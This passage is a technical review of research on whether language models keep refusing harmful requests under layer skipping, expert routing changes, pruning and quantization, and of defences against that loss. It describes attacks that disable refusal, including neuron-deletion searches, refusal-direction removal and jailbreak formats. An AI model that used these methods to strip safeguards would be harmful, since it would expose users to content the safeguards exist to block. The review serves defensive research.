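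Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 scored on the harmful side of the layer 20 probe's boundary and still received a harmful answer. The paper doesn't give the total number of harmful answers in this test, but if the model failed at its usual rate on WildJailbreak, there would have been about 83. In that case, the harm was readable from the activations in roughly three quarters of the failures.

The researchers also changed a single prefill decision above layer 16 and generated the answer again. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when layer 21 ran, and wrote it when layer 21 was skipped. In another, running layer 20 turned a harmful answer into a refusal. They counted a change only if two separate judges agreed on it:

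- Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in 6 combinations of prompt and layer.
- It left the refusal in place in 170 combinations.
- Running one skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in 1 combination.

Skipping one layer stopped the model from refusing in 6 of 176 cases (3.4 percent). The paper takes the 170 unchanged refusals as evidence that the effect is selective. They may also show that refusal is redundant across layers and usually survives the loss of any one. The six changes are weak evidence that particular layers have a special role, because almost any small disturbance can change a few answers, as Kaya found with 8-bit rounding. The experiment did not compare layer skipping with a random disturbance of the same size.

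In another test, the team took the layer 16 activations from a request to teach attackers how to exploit security flaws. They inserted these activations, at the last prompt token only, into a request to teach developers how to repair the flaws. The model began with "I am not capable of providing tutorials" but went on to discuss repairs. Inserting a random vector of the same size did not have this effect. The test used only one pair of prompts, but it suggests that the signal at layer 16 helps trigger refusal and is not just readable by a probe.

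Looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, can also lose refusal behaviour while still distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* compares the reasoning version of Ouro 1.4B at two passes with the same model at the full four. With two passes, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.5 to 69.2 percent, while the share of harmful requests that received real help rose from 3.8 to 20.5 percent. Even after one pass, a probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as after four (0.967 against 0.986). Adding a refusal direction to the one-pass model made it refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones again. These experiments used no adapters and changed no weights, so they avoid one of the main uncertainties about FlexiDepth, which is whether changes in refusal come from its adapters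 or from skipping layers.

### How SafeDepth learns where to skip

If some layers matter more than others, a router might learn to keep the computation required for refusal and skip the rest. Li and Harris propose SafeDepth, which can skip any of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers. As in FlexiDepth, the original weights stay fixed, each layer has an adapter, and a token that skips a layer still produces keys and values that later tokens can use.

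Training starts with the adapters. For a token's vector $h$, the adapter's output is:

$$\tilde{h} = h + W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{down}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)\big)$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ compresses the vector, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ expands the result to full size. The adapter learns to match the full layer's output in position and direction, so the router starts with a skipping path that already approximates the layer.

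A single router serves all layers. It combines the token's vector with one code for the layer and another for the inference phase, so its decisions can differ between prefill and decoding. It calculates one score for running the layer and one for skipping it, and chooses the option with the higher score. The first training stage adjusts the router and the adapters together on Tulu-v2. Its loss rewards correct next-token predictions and agreement with the full-depth model, and penalizes running layers.

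The second phase adds safety. An unsafe answer doesn't reveal which of thousands of routing decisions caused it, so the method searches for them:

1. Reverse the decisions at one layer for all prompt tokens and generate the whole answer again.
2. If the answer becomes safe, restore the original decisions and try reversing the decision for one token at a time at that layer.
3. Keep the changes that lead to a safe, complete answer. If no single change works, try small combinations.

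Each change can go in either direction, because skipping a layer may also make an answer safer. The router then learns to prefer the successful changes. With $S(G)$ for the router's score for a change $G$, $\mathcal{P}$ for the successful changes and $\mathcal{C}$ for all those tested, the loss for one request is:

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{G \in \mathcal{P}} e^{S(G)}}{\sum_{G \in \mathcal{C}} e^{S(G)}}$$

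If the search tests three changes and only one works, and the router scores that one 1 and the others 0, the loss is 0.55. Raising the successful change's score to 2 lowers the loss to 0.24. An additional term protects routes that already give good answers, including answers to harmless requests. The method repeats the search after each update because a new route changes the activations that later decisions depend on. This phase updates only the router, using training prompts from WildJailbreak and GSM8K. At run time, the router makes its choices without a search or a judge.

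### Results and ablations

SafeDepth gave fewer unsafe responses than FlexiDepth on all five sets of harmful requests. The unsafe response rate fell from 55.4 to 25.3 percent on HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, from 41.0 to 21.0 percent on the JailbreakBench attacks, from 11.9 to 5.7 percent on plain HarmBench requests, and from 1.6 to 0.9 percent on StrongREJECT. The next table also includes versions of SafeDepth with some parts removed.

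| | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | False refusals, XSTest | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 8.3% | 4.4% | 70.4% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.7% | 12.0% | 65.7% |
| SafeDepth | 30.2% | 4.0% | 66.6% |
| Without the safety phase | 46.8% | 15.2% | 67.8% |
| Without adapters | 39.2% | 16.4% | 4.0% |
| Without retained keys and values | 68.8% | 66.0% | 0.8% |

The safety phase lowered both unsafe responses and false refusals, so the model did not simply learn to refuse more. This phase changes only the router, so the improvement must come from different choices of layers. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of layers affects refusal independently of what the adapters have learned. But without a comparison to a simpler use of the same safety data, such as training the adapters on refusals, it is unclear whether the compute-intensive search is necessary.

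The versions without adapters or retained keys and values could solve almost no mathematics problems, so their unsafe-response rates don't show that these parts have a special role in safety.

SafeDepth saves computation only on some prompts. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the total computation for prompt and answer, in trillions of operations.

| | WildJailbreak, tokens | WildJailbreak, computation | GSM8K, tokens | GSM8K, computation |
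|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 123 | 3.97 | 167 | 3.70 |
| FlexiDepth | 358 | 7.07 | 188 | 3.19 |
| SafeDepth | 252 | 5.34 | 145 | 2.60 |

On GSM8K, SafeDepth needed 30 percent less computation than the full model, partly because its answers were 13 percent shorter. On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth needed 35 percent more computation than the full model and FlexiDepth needed 78 percent more, because both answered harmful requests they should have refused, and refusals are usually short.

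### How much of the damage SafeDepth repairs

SafeDepth still answered 29 of the 96 WildJailbreak prompts unsafely, or 30.2 percent (95 percent interval 22 to 40), more than three times the full model's rate. FlexiDepth answered 40 unsafely. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference of 11.5 points has a 95 percent interval from −2 to 25, so this test alone doesn't establish that SafeDepth is safer than FlexiDepth. A paired comparison might, because both systems answered the same prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many answers changed from unsafe to safe or the reverse.

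The evidence is much stronger on the other jailbreaks. The percentages appear to come from 1,600 test cases for the human-written jailbreaks and 200 for the JailbreakBench attacks, so reductions of 30 and 20 points are very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither set was used in training, so it is less likely that the router merely learned the style of WildJailbreak. SafeDepth's rates on these two sets were still 2.8 and 4.7 times the full model's.

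The ablation of the safety phase, like the test of the two phases of inference, seems to compare rates measured on different sets of prompts. The rate of 46.8 percent matches a whole number of answers out of 250 prompts, while 30.2 percent matches one only for the 96 prompts of the main test. The difference would be statistically significant if the two sets were equally difficult, but the paper doesn't show that they were. SafeDepth's rates on plain HarmBench and StrongREJECT requests (5.72 and 0.92 percent) also don't match whole numbers of answers out of 159 and 313, the totals that fit every other model's rates. They may be averages over several runs, or errors.

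The abstract describes task performance as largely preserved, but SafeDepth's MMLU score fell from 67.0 to 58.8 percent. That is a loss of 19 percent of the full model's margin over guessing, compared with 3 percent for FlexiDepth. SafeDepth's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 53.4 to 47.1 percent. Compared with FlexiDepth, SafeDepth therefore improves routing but also trades knowledge for refusal. SafeDepth can also skip layers in the first half of the model, which may explain its larger loss of knowledge. Limiting it to the last 16 layers would have made the comparison more direct.

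Another useful baseline would be a rule that runs all layers whenever a probe at layer 16 detects harm. FlexiDepth already computes the layer 16 activations before it can skip any layers, and harmless requests would keep most of their compute savings. The rule would not help with disguised requests that the probe missed, and it would use more compute on harmless requests that the probe flagged.

It is also unclear whether a router's protective choices would survive further training of the model, because routers take activations as input and fine-tuning changes those activations. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* reports that the router in SkipGPT, another layer-skipping method, originally ran 81 percent of the model's blocks. After the model was fine-tuned with small added matrices, the unchanged router ran 97 percent. Running more of the model is probably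 safer, but fine-tuning could also lead SafeDepth's router to skip layers it had learned to keep.

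## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models run every layer for every token, but in each layer a router chooses only a few experts to process the token. Refusal could depend on that choice, if harmful requests go to experts that specialize in declining them. It could also depend on computation inside the experts, if the same ones handle a topic whether the model answers or refuses. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that weakened refusal by interfering with a few experts, but either account could explain those results.

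### Top-k routing

The router gives each expert $i$ a score $r_i$ for the token's vector $x$ and selects the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs $f_i(x)$, weighted by score:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} w_i f_i(x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} e^{r_j}}$$

Here is an invented layer with four experts and $k = 2$. The probabilities apply the same formula to all four experts.

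| Expert | Score | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.14 | not run |
| D | −1.0 | 0.03 | not run |

If a change in wording raised expert C's score to 1.1, C would replace B and the layer would lose B's contribution entirely. Some models use the probabilities as weights without rescaling them, so the weights of A and B would sum to 0.83 instead of 1. Mixtral 8x7B runs 2 of 8 experts in each layer, OLMoE runs 8 of 64, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128.

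### Three probes of what routing follows

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, argue that routers choose experts mainly by topic. They compared routing in pairs of texts using two measures. One is the number of experts that two texts share among the eight each uses most in a layer. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the router's probabilities $p$ and $q$, which is 0 when they are identical:

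$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q \,\Vert\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

In one probe, the team ran each model on two supplied answers to the same harmful request, one refusing and one complying. For comparison, they also ran each model on pairs of refusals to different harmful requests.

| | Shared experts, refusing and complying | Shared experts, two refusals | Divergence, refusing and complying | Divergence, two refusals |
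|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

By both measures, a refusal resembled a compliant answer to the same request more than it resembled a refusal of another request. This is good evidence against a separate group of experts for writing refusals. It is weaker evidence about the decision to refuse, because both answers followed the same prompt, which the same experts had processed in both runs.

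Another probe put an instruction to refuse before harmless coding and translation requests. Coding requests with the instruction shared an average of 7.04 of their top eight experts with the same requests without it, and translation requests shared 7.68. Coding and translation requests that both had the instruction shared only 2.93 with each other. Some of the overlap between requests with and without the instruction is automatic, since the two versions consist mostly of the same words.

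The remaining probe comes closest to testing whether routers respond to harmful intent. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same topic and sentence structure. The routing divergence within these pairs was 0.101, compared with 0.236 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.228 for random pairs of harmless ones. Changing the intent therefore shifted routing more than 40 percent as much as changing the whole request. The few words that differed may account for some of that shift, but the result does not rule out a role for routing in refusal.

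### A shortcut in safety training

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, argue that when safety training adjusts all the parameters, the router can learn to send jailbreak prompts to experts that already refuse. The model then passes safety tests although the experts that produced the harmful answers have hardly changed, and a new jailbreak may reach them again. The paper calls this an alignment shortcut.

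One test in the paper that introduced the RASA training method recorded which experts the original OLMoE used for jailbreak prompts. These prompts scrambled the request's text, embedded it in nested stories, or surrounded it with persuasive arguments. The test then forced safety-trained copies of OLMoE to use the same experts while processing the prompt, but let them choose experts normally while writing their answers.

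| Safe responses | Scrambled text | Nested stories | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| All parameters trained | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| All parameters trained, original routing | 61% | 54% | 55% |
| RASA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RASA, original routing | 94% | 96% | 96% |

With the original routing, the fully trained models kept only 27 to 49 percent of their safety gain, compared with 89 to 96 percent for the RASA models. The new routes were evidently important to refusal in the fully trained models. Full training also reduced the use of the experts most associated with successful jailbreaks, but only by 15 to 18 percent.

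The comparison also favours RASA because RASA trains experts while the router is frozen. Restoring the original routing therefore puts a RASA model in nearly the same conditions its experts were trained under. In a fully trained model, restoring the routing combines experts and routes that were never used together. This mismatch could weaken refusal even if training had corrected the harmful experts.

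The fully trained models also poorly represent models with ordinary safety training. According to the paper's ablation figures, they refused 72 to 100 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts. The one trained on nested stories scored about zero on MMLU, far below chance, so it was probably refusing exam questions too. Developers normally include helpful answers in safety training to prevent such excessive refusal. The experiment shows that a shortcut is possible, but not how common shortcuts are in released models.

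### Repairing the experts before the router

RASA starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one plainly and one as a jailbreak. It keeps a pair only if the model refuses the plain version and answers the jailbreak. Training then alternates between two phases, after this selection step:

1. For each expert, subtract how often it is active on the plain versions from how often it is active on the jailbreaks. Select roughly the top 10 to 15 percent of experts.
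2. Freeze the router and train only the selected experts to refuse the jailbreaks.
3. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat the jailbreaks like the plain versions.

With $\bar{p}_l$ for the router's average probabilities in layer $l$, and $L$ for the number of layers, the loss in the router phase is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D\!\left(\bar{p}_l^{\,\mathrm{plain}} \,\Vert\, \bar{p}_l^{\,\mathrm{jailbreak}}\right)$$

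The paper selects experts that jailbreaks activate more often and calls them safety-critical, but more frequent activation doesn't imply that removing these experts would weaken refusal.

Training on all three jailbreaks raised the share of safe responses to at least 97 percent in Mixtral, at least 98 percent in OLMoE, and 100 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had started at 4 to 9 percent. MMLU scores did not fall in OLMoE or Qwen, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 17 to 24 percent in OLMoE and from 5 to 24 percent in Qwen. RASA is also weaker against attackers who adapt over several turns of conversation. Even a version designed for conversations gave safe responses only 45 to 55 percent of the time.

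The ablations show how much each phase contributed in OLMoE. The table gives safe responses to the kind of jailbreak used in training.

| Parts trained | Scrambled text | Nested stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 10% |
| Router only | 18% | 8% |
| Selected experts only | 100% | 90% |
| Experts and router in turn | 100% | 100% |

Training only the router to send jailbreaks along the same routes as refused requests did not bring refusal back. The routes may not have matched exactly, because the loss compares averages over many prompts. Still, this result is among the paper's best evidence that refusal depends mainly on what the experts compute.

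Liang and colleagues also copied only the repaired experts into the original model, which raised safe responses from 10 to 74 percent. Changing experts can therefore restore most refusals without changing the router's weights. In the reverse test, they reset the selected experts in the repaired model to their original weights, and safe responses fell from 100 to 31 percent. Resetting the same number of random experts lowered them only to 92 percent. This comparison is less informative, because resetting the selected experts undoes most of the training, while resetting random ones undoes little of it.

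The repair may not have to target these particular experts. Training an equal number of random experts also made the model almost perfectly safe against the jailbreak used in training, but with 22 to 72 points more false refusals. The team attributes this to the routing shortcut, but a simpler explanation is that many different sets of experts can learn to refuse.

### Where the two accounts differ

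Both papers suggest that much of refusal happens inside experts that the model would use anyway. They disagree about whether routing also responds to safety. Zhang and colleagues found that routing changes relatively little with intent, while Liang and colleagues found experts that are more active when a jailbreak succeeds.

The findings may be compatible, because the *RASET* pairs have the same form but different intent, and the reverse is true of the RASA pairs. Embedding a request in a story adds a lot of fictional text, so a router that follows topic should send it to different experts. The selected experts may therefore specialize in fiction or scrambled text, not in harm. In OLMoE, 86 to 96 percent of them were in the first four of 16 layers, where a model is more likely to be processing wording than intent.

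The sets of experts selected for different jailbreaks overlapped about five times as much as random sets would, so style can't explain the whole selection. A useful control would put harmless requests into the same jailbreak formats. If these requests activated the same experts, the selection would mostly reflect format.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suggest that part of the refusal signal may also bypass the experts. In three models, they compared refusal directions computed from a whole layer's output with directions computed from a single expert's output. A single expert's direction had on average 78 percent of the whole-layer direction's effect when the search could choose any layer, but only 54 percent at the layer that worked best for the whole-layer direction. They attribute the gap to contributions from attention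 and earlier layers. GPT-OSS was the only model in which experts chosen more often for harmful prompts gave better directions than random experts, which is another reason to be cautious about identifying safety experts by how often they run.

### An experiment that would separate them

Neither paper changes the choice of experts without also changing the prompt or the weights. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, did this for format and topic in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They added a fixed amount to chosen experts' scores, so those experts ran on input that would not otherwise have been routed to them.

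In Python code, a colon can introduce a data type. Sending such colons to the experts that usually process colons in clock times raised the share of digits in the text that followed from 9 to 79 percent, while sending them to random experts produced 2 percent. Sending tokens to experts associated with religion made religious words about seven times as likely as sending them to random experts did, but their probability stayed below 1 percent. For money, the shift in probabilities hardly affected what the model wrote. Routing can thus determine the form of an answer, but its influence on the topic may be too weak to appear in the text.

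The same method could test refusal. Researchers would run matched harmful and harmless requests, each with the experts the router chose for the other. If refusal depends on the choice of experts, the model should begin to answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. If it depends on what the experts compute from the request, the swap should make little difference. Researchers would again need random experts as a control, since any unfamiliar route might disturb refusal.

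Researchers could also test for the shortcut by running the original model with the routes of its safety-trained copy. Liang and colleagues ran the reverse test, using the trained weights with the original routes, but not this one. If the original model refused harmful requests on the trained routes, rerouting alone would be enough to explain the safety gain.

### Choosing experts and reducing their number

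Mixture-of-experts models have their routers from the start, so safety training adjusts the experts under the routing the model will later use. Developers usually add layer-skipping routers such as FlexiDepth's after safety training, so that training never covered the paths that skip layers. However, according to *Router Prior Bias* (2026), common fine-tuning tools often leave the mixture-of-experts router out of later training. Even then, the experts learn to refuse on the routes the frozen router selects.

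An operator can remove this advantage by running fewer experts than the model was trained with. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this way of saving computation in nine models, keeping about two thirds of the selected experts. Under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, the unsafe-response rate rose significantly in three:

| | Experts per token | Change in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
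| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 instead of 4 | +18.4 points |
| OLMoE | 6 instead of 8 | +9.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 instead of 6 | +6.6 points |

MMLU fell by less than 2 points in these models, so a capability test would not have shown the damage. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B-A3B, became safer. All three models that became less safe use the router's probabilities without rescaling, so dropping an expert also lowers the total weight of the experts' output. None of the four models that rescale became significantly less safe, but neither did two that don't, so the lack of rescaling can be only part of the explanation.

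As with FlexiDepth, most of the damage arose early. Running all the selected experts for the prompt and the first generated token cut the increase to at most 0.9 points. The proposed repair, SafeStart, runs them all for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens, then switches to the smaller number. It kept the rate of unsafe responses within about 2 points of the original models' rates and preserved at least 85 percent of the generation speedup when the system handled 8 or 32 requests at once.

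## Training refusal to survive the loss of neurons

Several 2026 studies retrain the model so that it still refuses when some of its neurons are missing, whereas SafeStart protects refusal by running more of the model at the start of an answer. The studies build on the finding that deleting a small set of neurons can disable refusal, and try to increase the number that must be deleted to do so.

### Why a spread-out margin should help

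Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, explain the idea with a simple linear model. They describe refusal as a margin $r$, the amount by which the model favours refusing over complying, and assume that each neuron $j$ adds a fixed contribution $c_j$ to a constant $b$:

$$r = b + \sum_j c_j$$

The model refuses as long as $r$ is positive. Deleting a set $S$ of $k$ neurons removes their contributions, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the loss:

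$$r_{-S} = r - \sum_{j \in S} c_j \;\ge\; r - \sqrt{k \sum_j c_j^2}$$

The sum of squares is large when a few neurons contribute most of the margin. Suppose that $b$ is zero and the margin is 4, either from 4 neurons contributing 1 each or from 40 contributing 0.1 each.

| Neurons deleted | Margin left, 4 neurons | Margin left, 40 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.6 |

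The sum of squares is 4 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. By the inequality, the margin after four deletions is at least 0 in the first case and 2.7 in the second.

Dropout can push training towards the second case. It sets each neuron to zero at random with probability $p$ and scales up the others so that the average margin stays the same. The margin then varies from step to step with variance $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$. At $p = 0.15$, the standard deviation is 0.84 with 4 neurons and 0.27 with 40. A drop in the margin raises the training loss more than an equal rise lowers it, so the average loss is lower when the margin varies less.

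In a real model, a neuron's contribution isn't fixed, because deleting an early neuron changes what later ones do. Forty neurons may also depend on the same few attention heads to detect the harm. Xie and colleagues therefore present the argument as a local explanation rather than a guarantee.

### Distributed Safety Alignment

Their method, Distributed Safety Alignment, first scores every feed-forward neuron by how much silencing it should raise the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on refusals. With $a_i$ for the neuron's activation, the score is the average over tokens and requests of:

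$$\max\left(0,\; -a_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i}\right)$$

This is SNIP's estimate applied to activations instead of weights, except that a neuron scores zero if silencing it should make refusal more likely.

The method then silences the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.5 percent of those in Qwen2.5 7B, throughout training. This targeted mask forces the model to refuse without them, and dropout on the other neurons discourages it from relying on a new small set. Training adjusts only the feed-forward weights, using a joint objective:

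$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{safe}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{general}}$$

The first term is the loss on refusals of harmful requests, and the second is the loss on useful answers to harmless ones. The model has to learn both with some neurons turned off. After training, all neurons are active again, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

To test the method, the team searched each finished model for its most important safety neurons and deleted about 3,700 of them. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that received unsafe answers. SafeNeuron is an earlier method that freezes safety neurons during preference training so that other parts of the model have to learn refusal.

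| After deletion | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.1% | 56.2% | 87.2% |
| Conventional safety training | 78.3% | 7.0% | 40.9% |
| SafeNeuron | 58.5% | 6.4% | 22.0% |
| Distributed Safety Alignment | 2.9% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

The defended models still work after the deletion, so damage to their general ability doesn't explain the low rates. The defended Qwen model scored 81.8 percent on GSM8K after the deletion, up from 80.7 percent before. With all neurons active, it wrongly refused 4.8 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest and correctly refused 99.5 percent of the unsafe ones, compared with 4.0 and 76.5 percent for the original model.

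It is less clear whether spreading refusal over more neurons explains the result. The team also tested plain supervised fine-tuning, the mask alone and dropout alone on Qwen2.5 7B. After the same attack, these versions gave 21 to 38 unsafe answers out of 313, compared with 279 for the original and 9 for the full method. Plain fine-tuning therefore accounts for at least 89 percent of the improvement.

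The size of the mask also affects how many harmless requests the model answers. With only 1,000 neurons masked, the model gave no unsafe answers after the deletion, which would make this version the best choice by unsafe-response rate alone, but it answered just 32.5 percent of harmless requests.

### Addition by Subtraction

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, remove critical neurons gradually. Their reason is that deleting them all at once damages the model's other abilities and leaves little refusal to build on. The method has four steps:

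1. Compare feed-forward activity on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. Select the 1 percent of neurons that differ most, silence them and search again, for five rounds in total.
2. Freeze all the selected neurons and set the most important fifth to zero.
3. Give the rest of the model preference training for safety. Every 200 steps, set another fifth of the selected neurons to zero.
4. When training ends, restore all the neurons.

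Pruning and retraining repeat in stages, but the search happens only once, before training. By the last stage, the model has to refuse without any of the neurons the search found. The finished model has both the restored neurons and whatever it learned to use in their place.

The researchers trained four models on 1,000 preference pairs, adding 1,000 harmless examples for the two Llama models. They then ran a published pruning attack that searched each trained model afresh for critical neurons. The scores below are the average harmfulness of answers to 313 requests, from 0 to 1. The pruning scores use the most harmful answer to each request from any round.

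| | Pruning, original | Pruning, defended | Refusal direction removed, original | Refusal direction removed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

This attack uses the same search that chose the neurons for training, so the defence might work only against that search. The defence also weakened a second attack, which finds neurons differently. That attack's score fell from 0.84 to 0.03 in Llama 3 8B, but only from 0.89 to 0.44 in Qwen3 4B.

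Much of the benefit came from removing the critical neurons. In Gemma, the same preference training without pruning lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and pruning random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Removing all the critical neurons at the start gave 0.38, and removing them gradually gave 0.23. Doubling the length of training raised the score to 0.32, so the method seems sensitive to its settings.

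Task ability changed little. Changes in MMLU scores ranged from −3.2 to +0.7 points, and the largest loss on any benchmark was 3.7 points, on ARC Challenge in Llama 3 8B. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points, which the paper describes as greater honesty and truthfulness. This gain probably has little to do with redundant neurons. In tests by Xie and colleagues, conventional safety training alone raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 53.4 to 64.5 percent, and their full method raised it to 66.3 percent.

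False refusals rose from 2 to 4 percent in Gemma, stayed at 4 percent in Llama 3.2 3B, and fell in the other two models. These rates come from 100 harmless XSTest prompts, and at least the Llama models were trained on the other 150. Those models may refuse more often when harmless requests are less like the ones in XSTest.

### Attackers that search again

A defence that only moved refusal to a new small set of neurons would fail against an attacker who looked for that set. All of these studies therefore repeated the search on the defended model, and some ran it for longer. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko extended their attack from 5 to 15 rounds, deleting about 15 percent of the neurons it could target, the scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39. Qwen3 4B's score more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.29, and was still rising. The paper doesn't report how well the models wrote after losing that many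 neurons, so some of the responses counted as safe may have been incoherent.

Xie and colleagues measured how many neurons an attacker had to delete to weaken refusal by a fixed amount, if the attacker searched again after each round of deletions. For Qwen2.5 7B, the number rose from 183 before their training to 8,004 after it. The paper doesn't define the threshold, but crossing it evidently didn't mean that refusal had collapsed, since in a related test the defended model gave unsafe answers to only 39 of 313 harmful requests after losing 10,191 neurons.

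In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) train a model to refuse while 5 percent of the neurons in each layer are silenced, and they update the list of neurons every 200 steps. They tested this defence against attackers who had full knowledge of it. One attacker ran the defence's own search for five rounds, and another used a more flexible classifier to find neurons that the defence might have missed. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses 9 percent of the time under the first attack and 5 percent under the second, compared with 83 and 75 percent without the defence.

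Under a standard pruning attack, the rate was 4 percent when the list was updated and 29 percent when it was made only once. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, by contrast, found that a single search was enough. It is also unclear why NeuronGuard works. The rate was 71 percent after refusal training without silenced neurons, and 78 percent when neurons were silenced but training left out the term that keeps the predictions of the complete and silenced models close. The second result suggests that practice at refusing without the critical neurons is not enough.

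These attackers knew how the defences chose neurons, but they still used importance scores to choose which ones to delete. An attack that chose neurons by how deleting them together affects refusal might expose weaknesses that these scores miss. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also exclude harmful fine-tuning from the attacks they try to resist.

A model that withstands neuron deletion may still be vulnerable to changes in its activations. With the refusal direction removed, Xie and colleagues' defended Qwen2.5 7B still answered 289 of 313 harmful requests, barely fewer than the original model's 299. The defense helped more in Llama 3.2 3B, where it reduced the number from 133 to 17. Many neurons can write to the same direction in the residual stream, so a model may have plenty of redundant neurons and still depend on one direction.

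### Training for tolerance to small changes

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, address damage that is spread thinly over the whole model. They first give a chat model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then 10 steps of zeroth-order optimization. This method estimates which way to change the weights $\theta$ by comparing the loss $f$ at two nearby points, without calculating derivatives:

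$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

Here $v$ is a random direction and $\beta$ sets the distance. Moving against $g$ lowers, on average, the loss over a neighbourhood of $\theta$ and not just at $\theta$ itself. The quantity the team wants to reduce is the gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{Rob}_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v\left[f(\theta + \rho v)\right] - f(\theta)$$

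If the loss is 0.2 at the trained weights but averages 0.5 after random changes of size $\rho$, the gap is 0.3. The paper proves that one suitably small zeroth-order step reduces the expected gap. The proof assumes that ordinary training has already reached a point where the gradient is zero, which is unlikely after a hundred steps.

The tests covered 4-bit quantization and random noise in the weights or activations of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The table shows unsafe-response rates for Llama on HarmBench.

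| | Original | After ordinary training | After 10 zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| Strong weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Ordinary training produced most of the improvement. The largest further gain from the zeroth-order steps, with 4-bit weights, is consistent with 20 unsafe answers out of 300 instead of 27. These steps seem to have hardly changed the model, since its perplexity moved only from 9.4069 to 9.4067 and its results under strong weight noise were identical. Tiny changes can still alter which way weights round, and Kaya's experiments showed that harmless rounding differences can change many answers. The gain at 4 bits may therefore be due to chance. On average, the ten zeroth-order steps did better than ten more steps of ordinary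 training, but the study doesn't measure false refusals.

### From lost neurons to rounding and skipped layers

None of the three neuron-based defences was tested with quantization or layer skipping, and Liu and colleagues did not test targeted pruning or layer skipping. Judging by the linear model, robustness to one of these changes may not imply robustness to another.

Spreading the margin across more neurons protects against losing a fixed number of them, but ordinary pruning removes a fixed share. Random pruning therefore removes the same fraction of the margin on average, however many neurons contribute to it. Xie and colleagues used Wanda scores in one test, but they deleted the highest-scoring neurons, whereas compression removes the lowest-scoring ones.

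Quantization disturbs every neuron slightly. Independent errors would partly cancel across 40 neurons, but if rounding weakened every contribution by 20 percent, the margin of 4 would fall to 3.2 whether it came from 4 neurons or 40. Some evidence also suggests that losing neurons and rounding weights affect different layers. In Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues found that SNIP ranked layers 13 to 16 as most important for safety and Wanda ranked layers 28 to 31, while the layers most sensitive to noise and rounding were 12, 24, 29 and 31. The 4-bit model gave unsafe answers 11.3 percent of the time after zeroth-order training on the SNIP layers and 13.7 percent after training on the Wanda layers, compared with 9.0 percent after training on the most sensitive layers.

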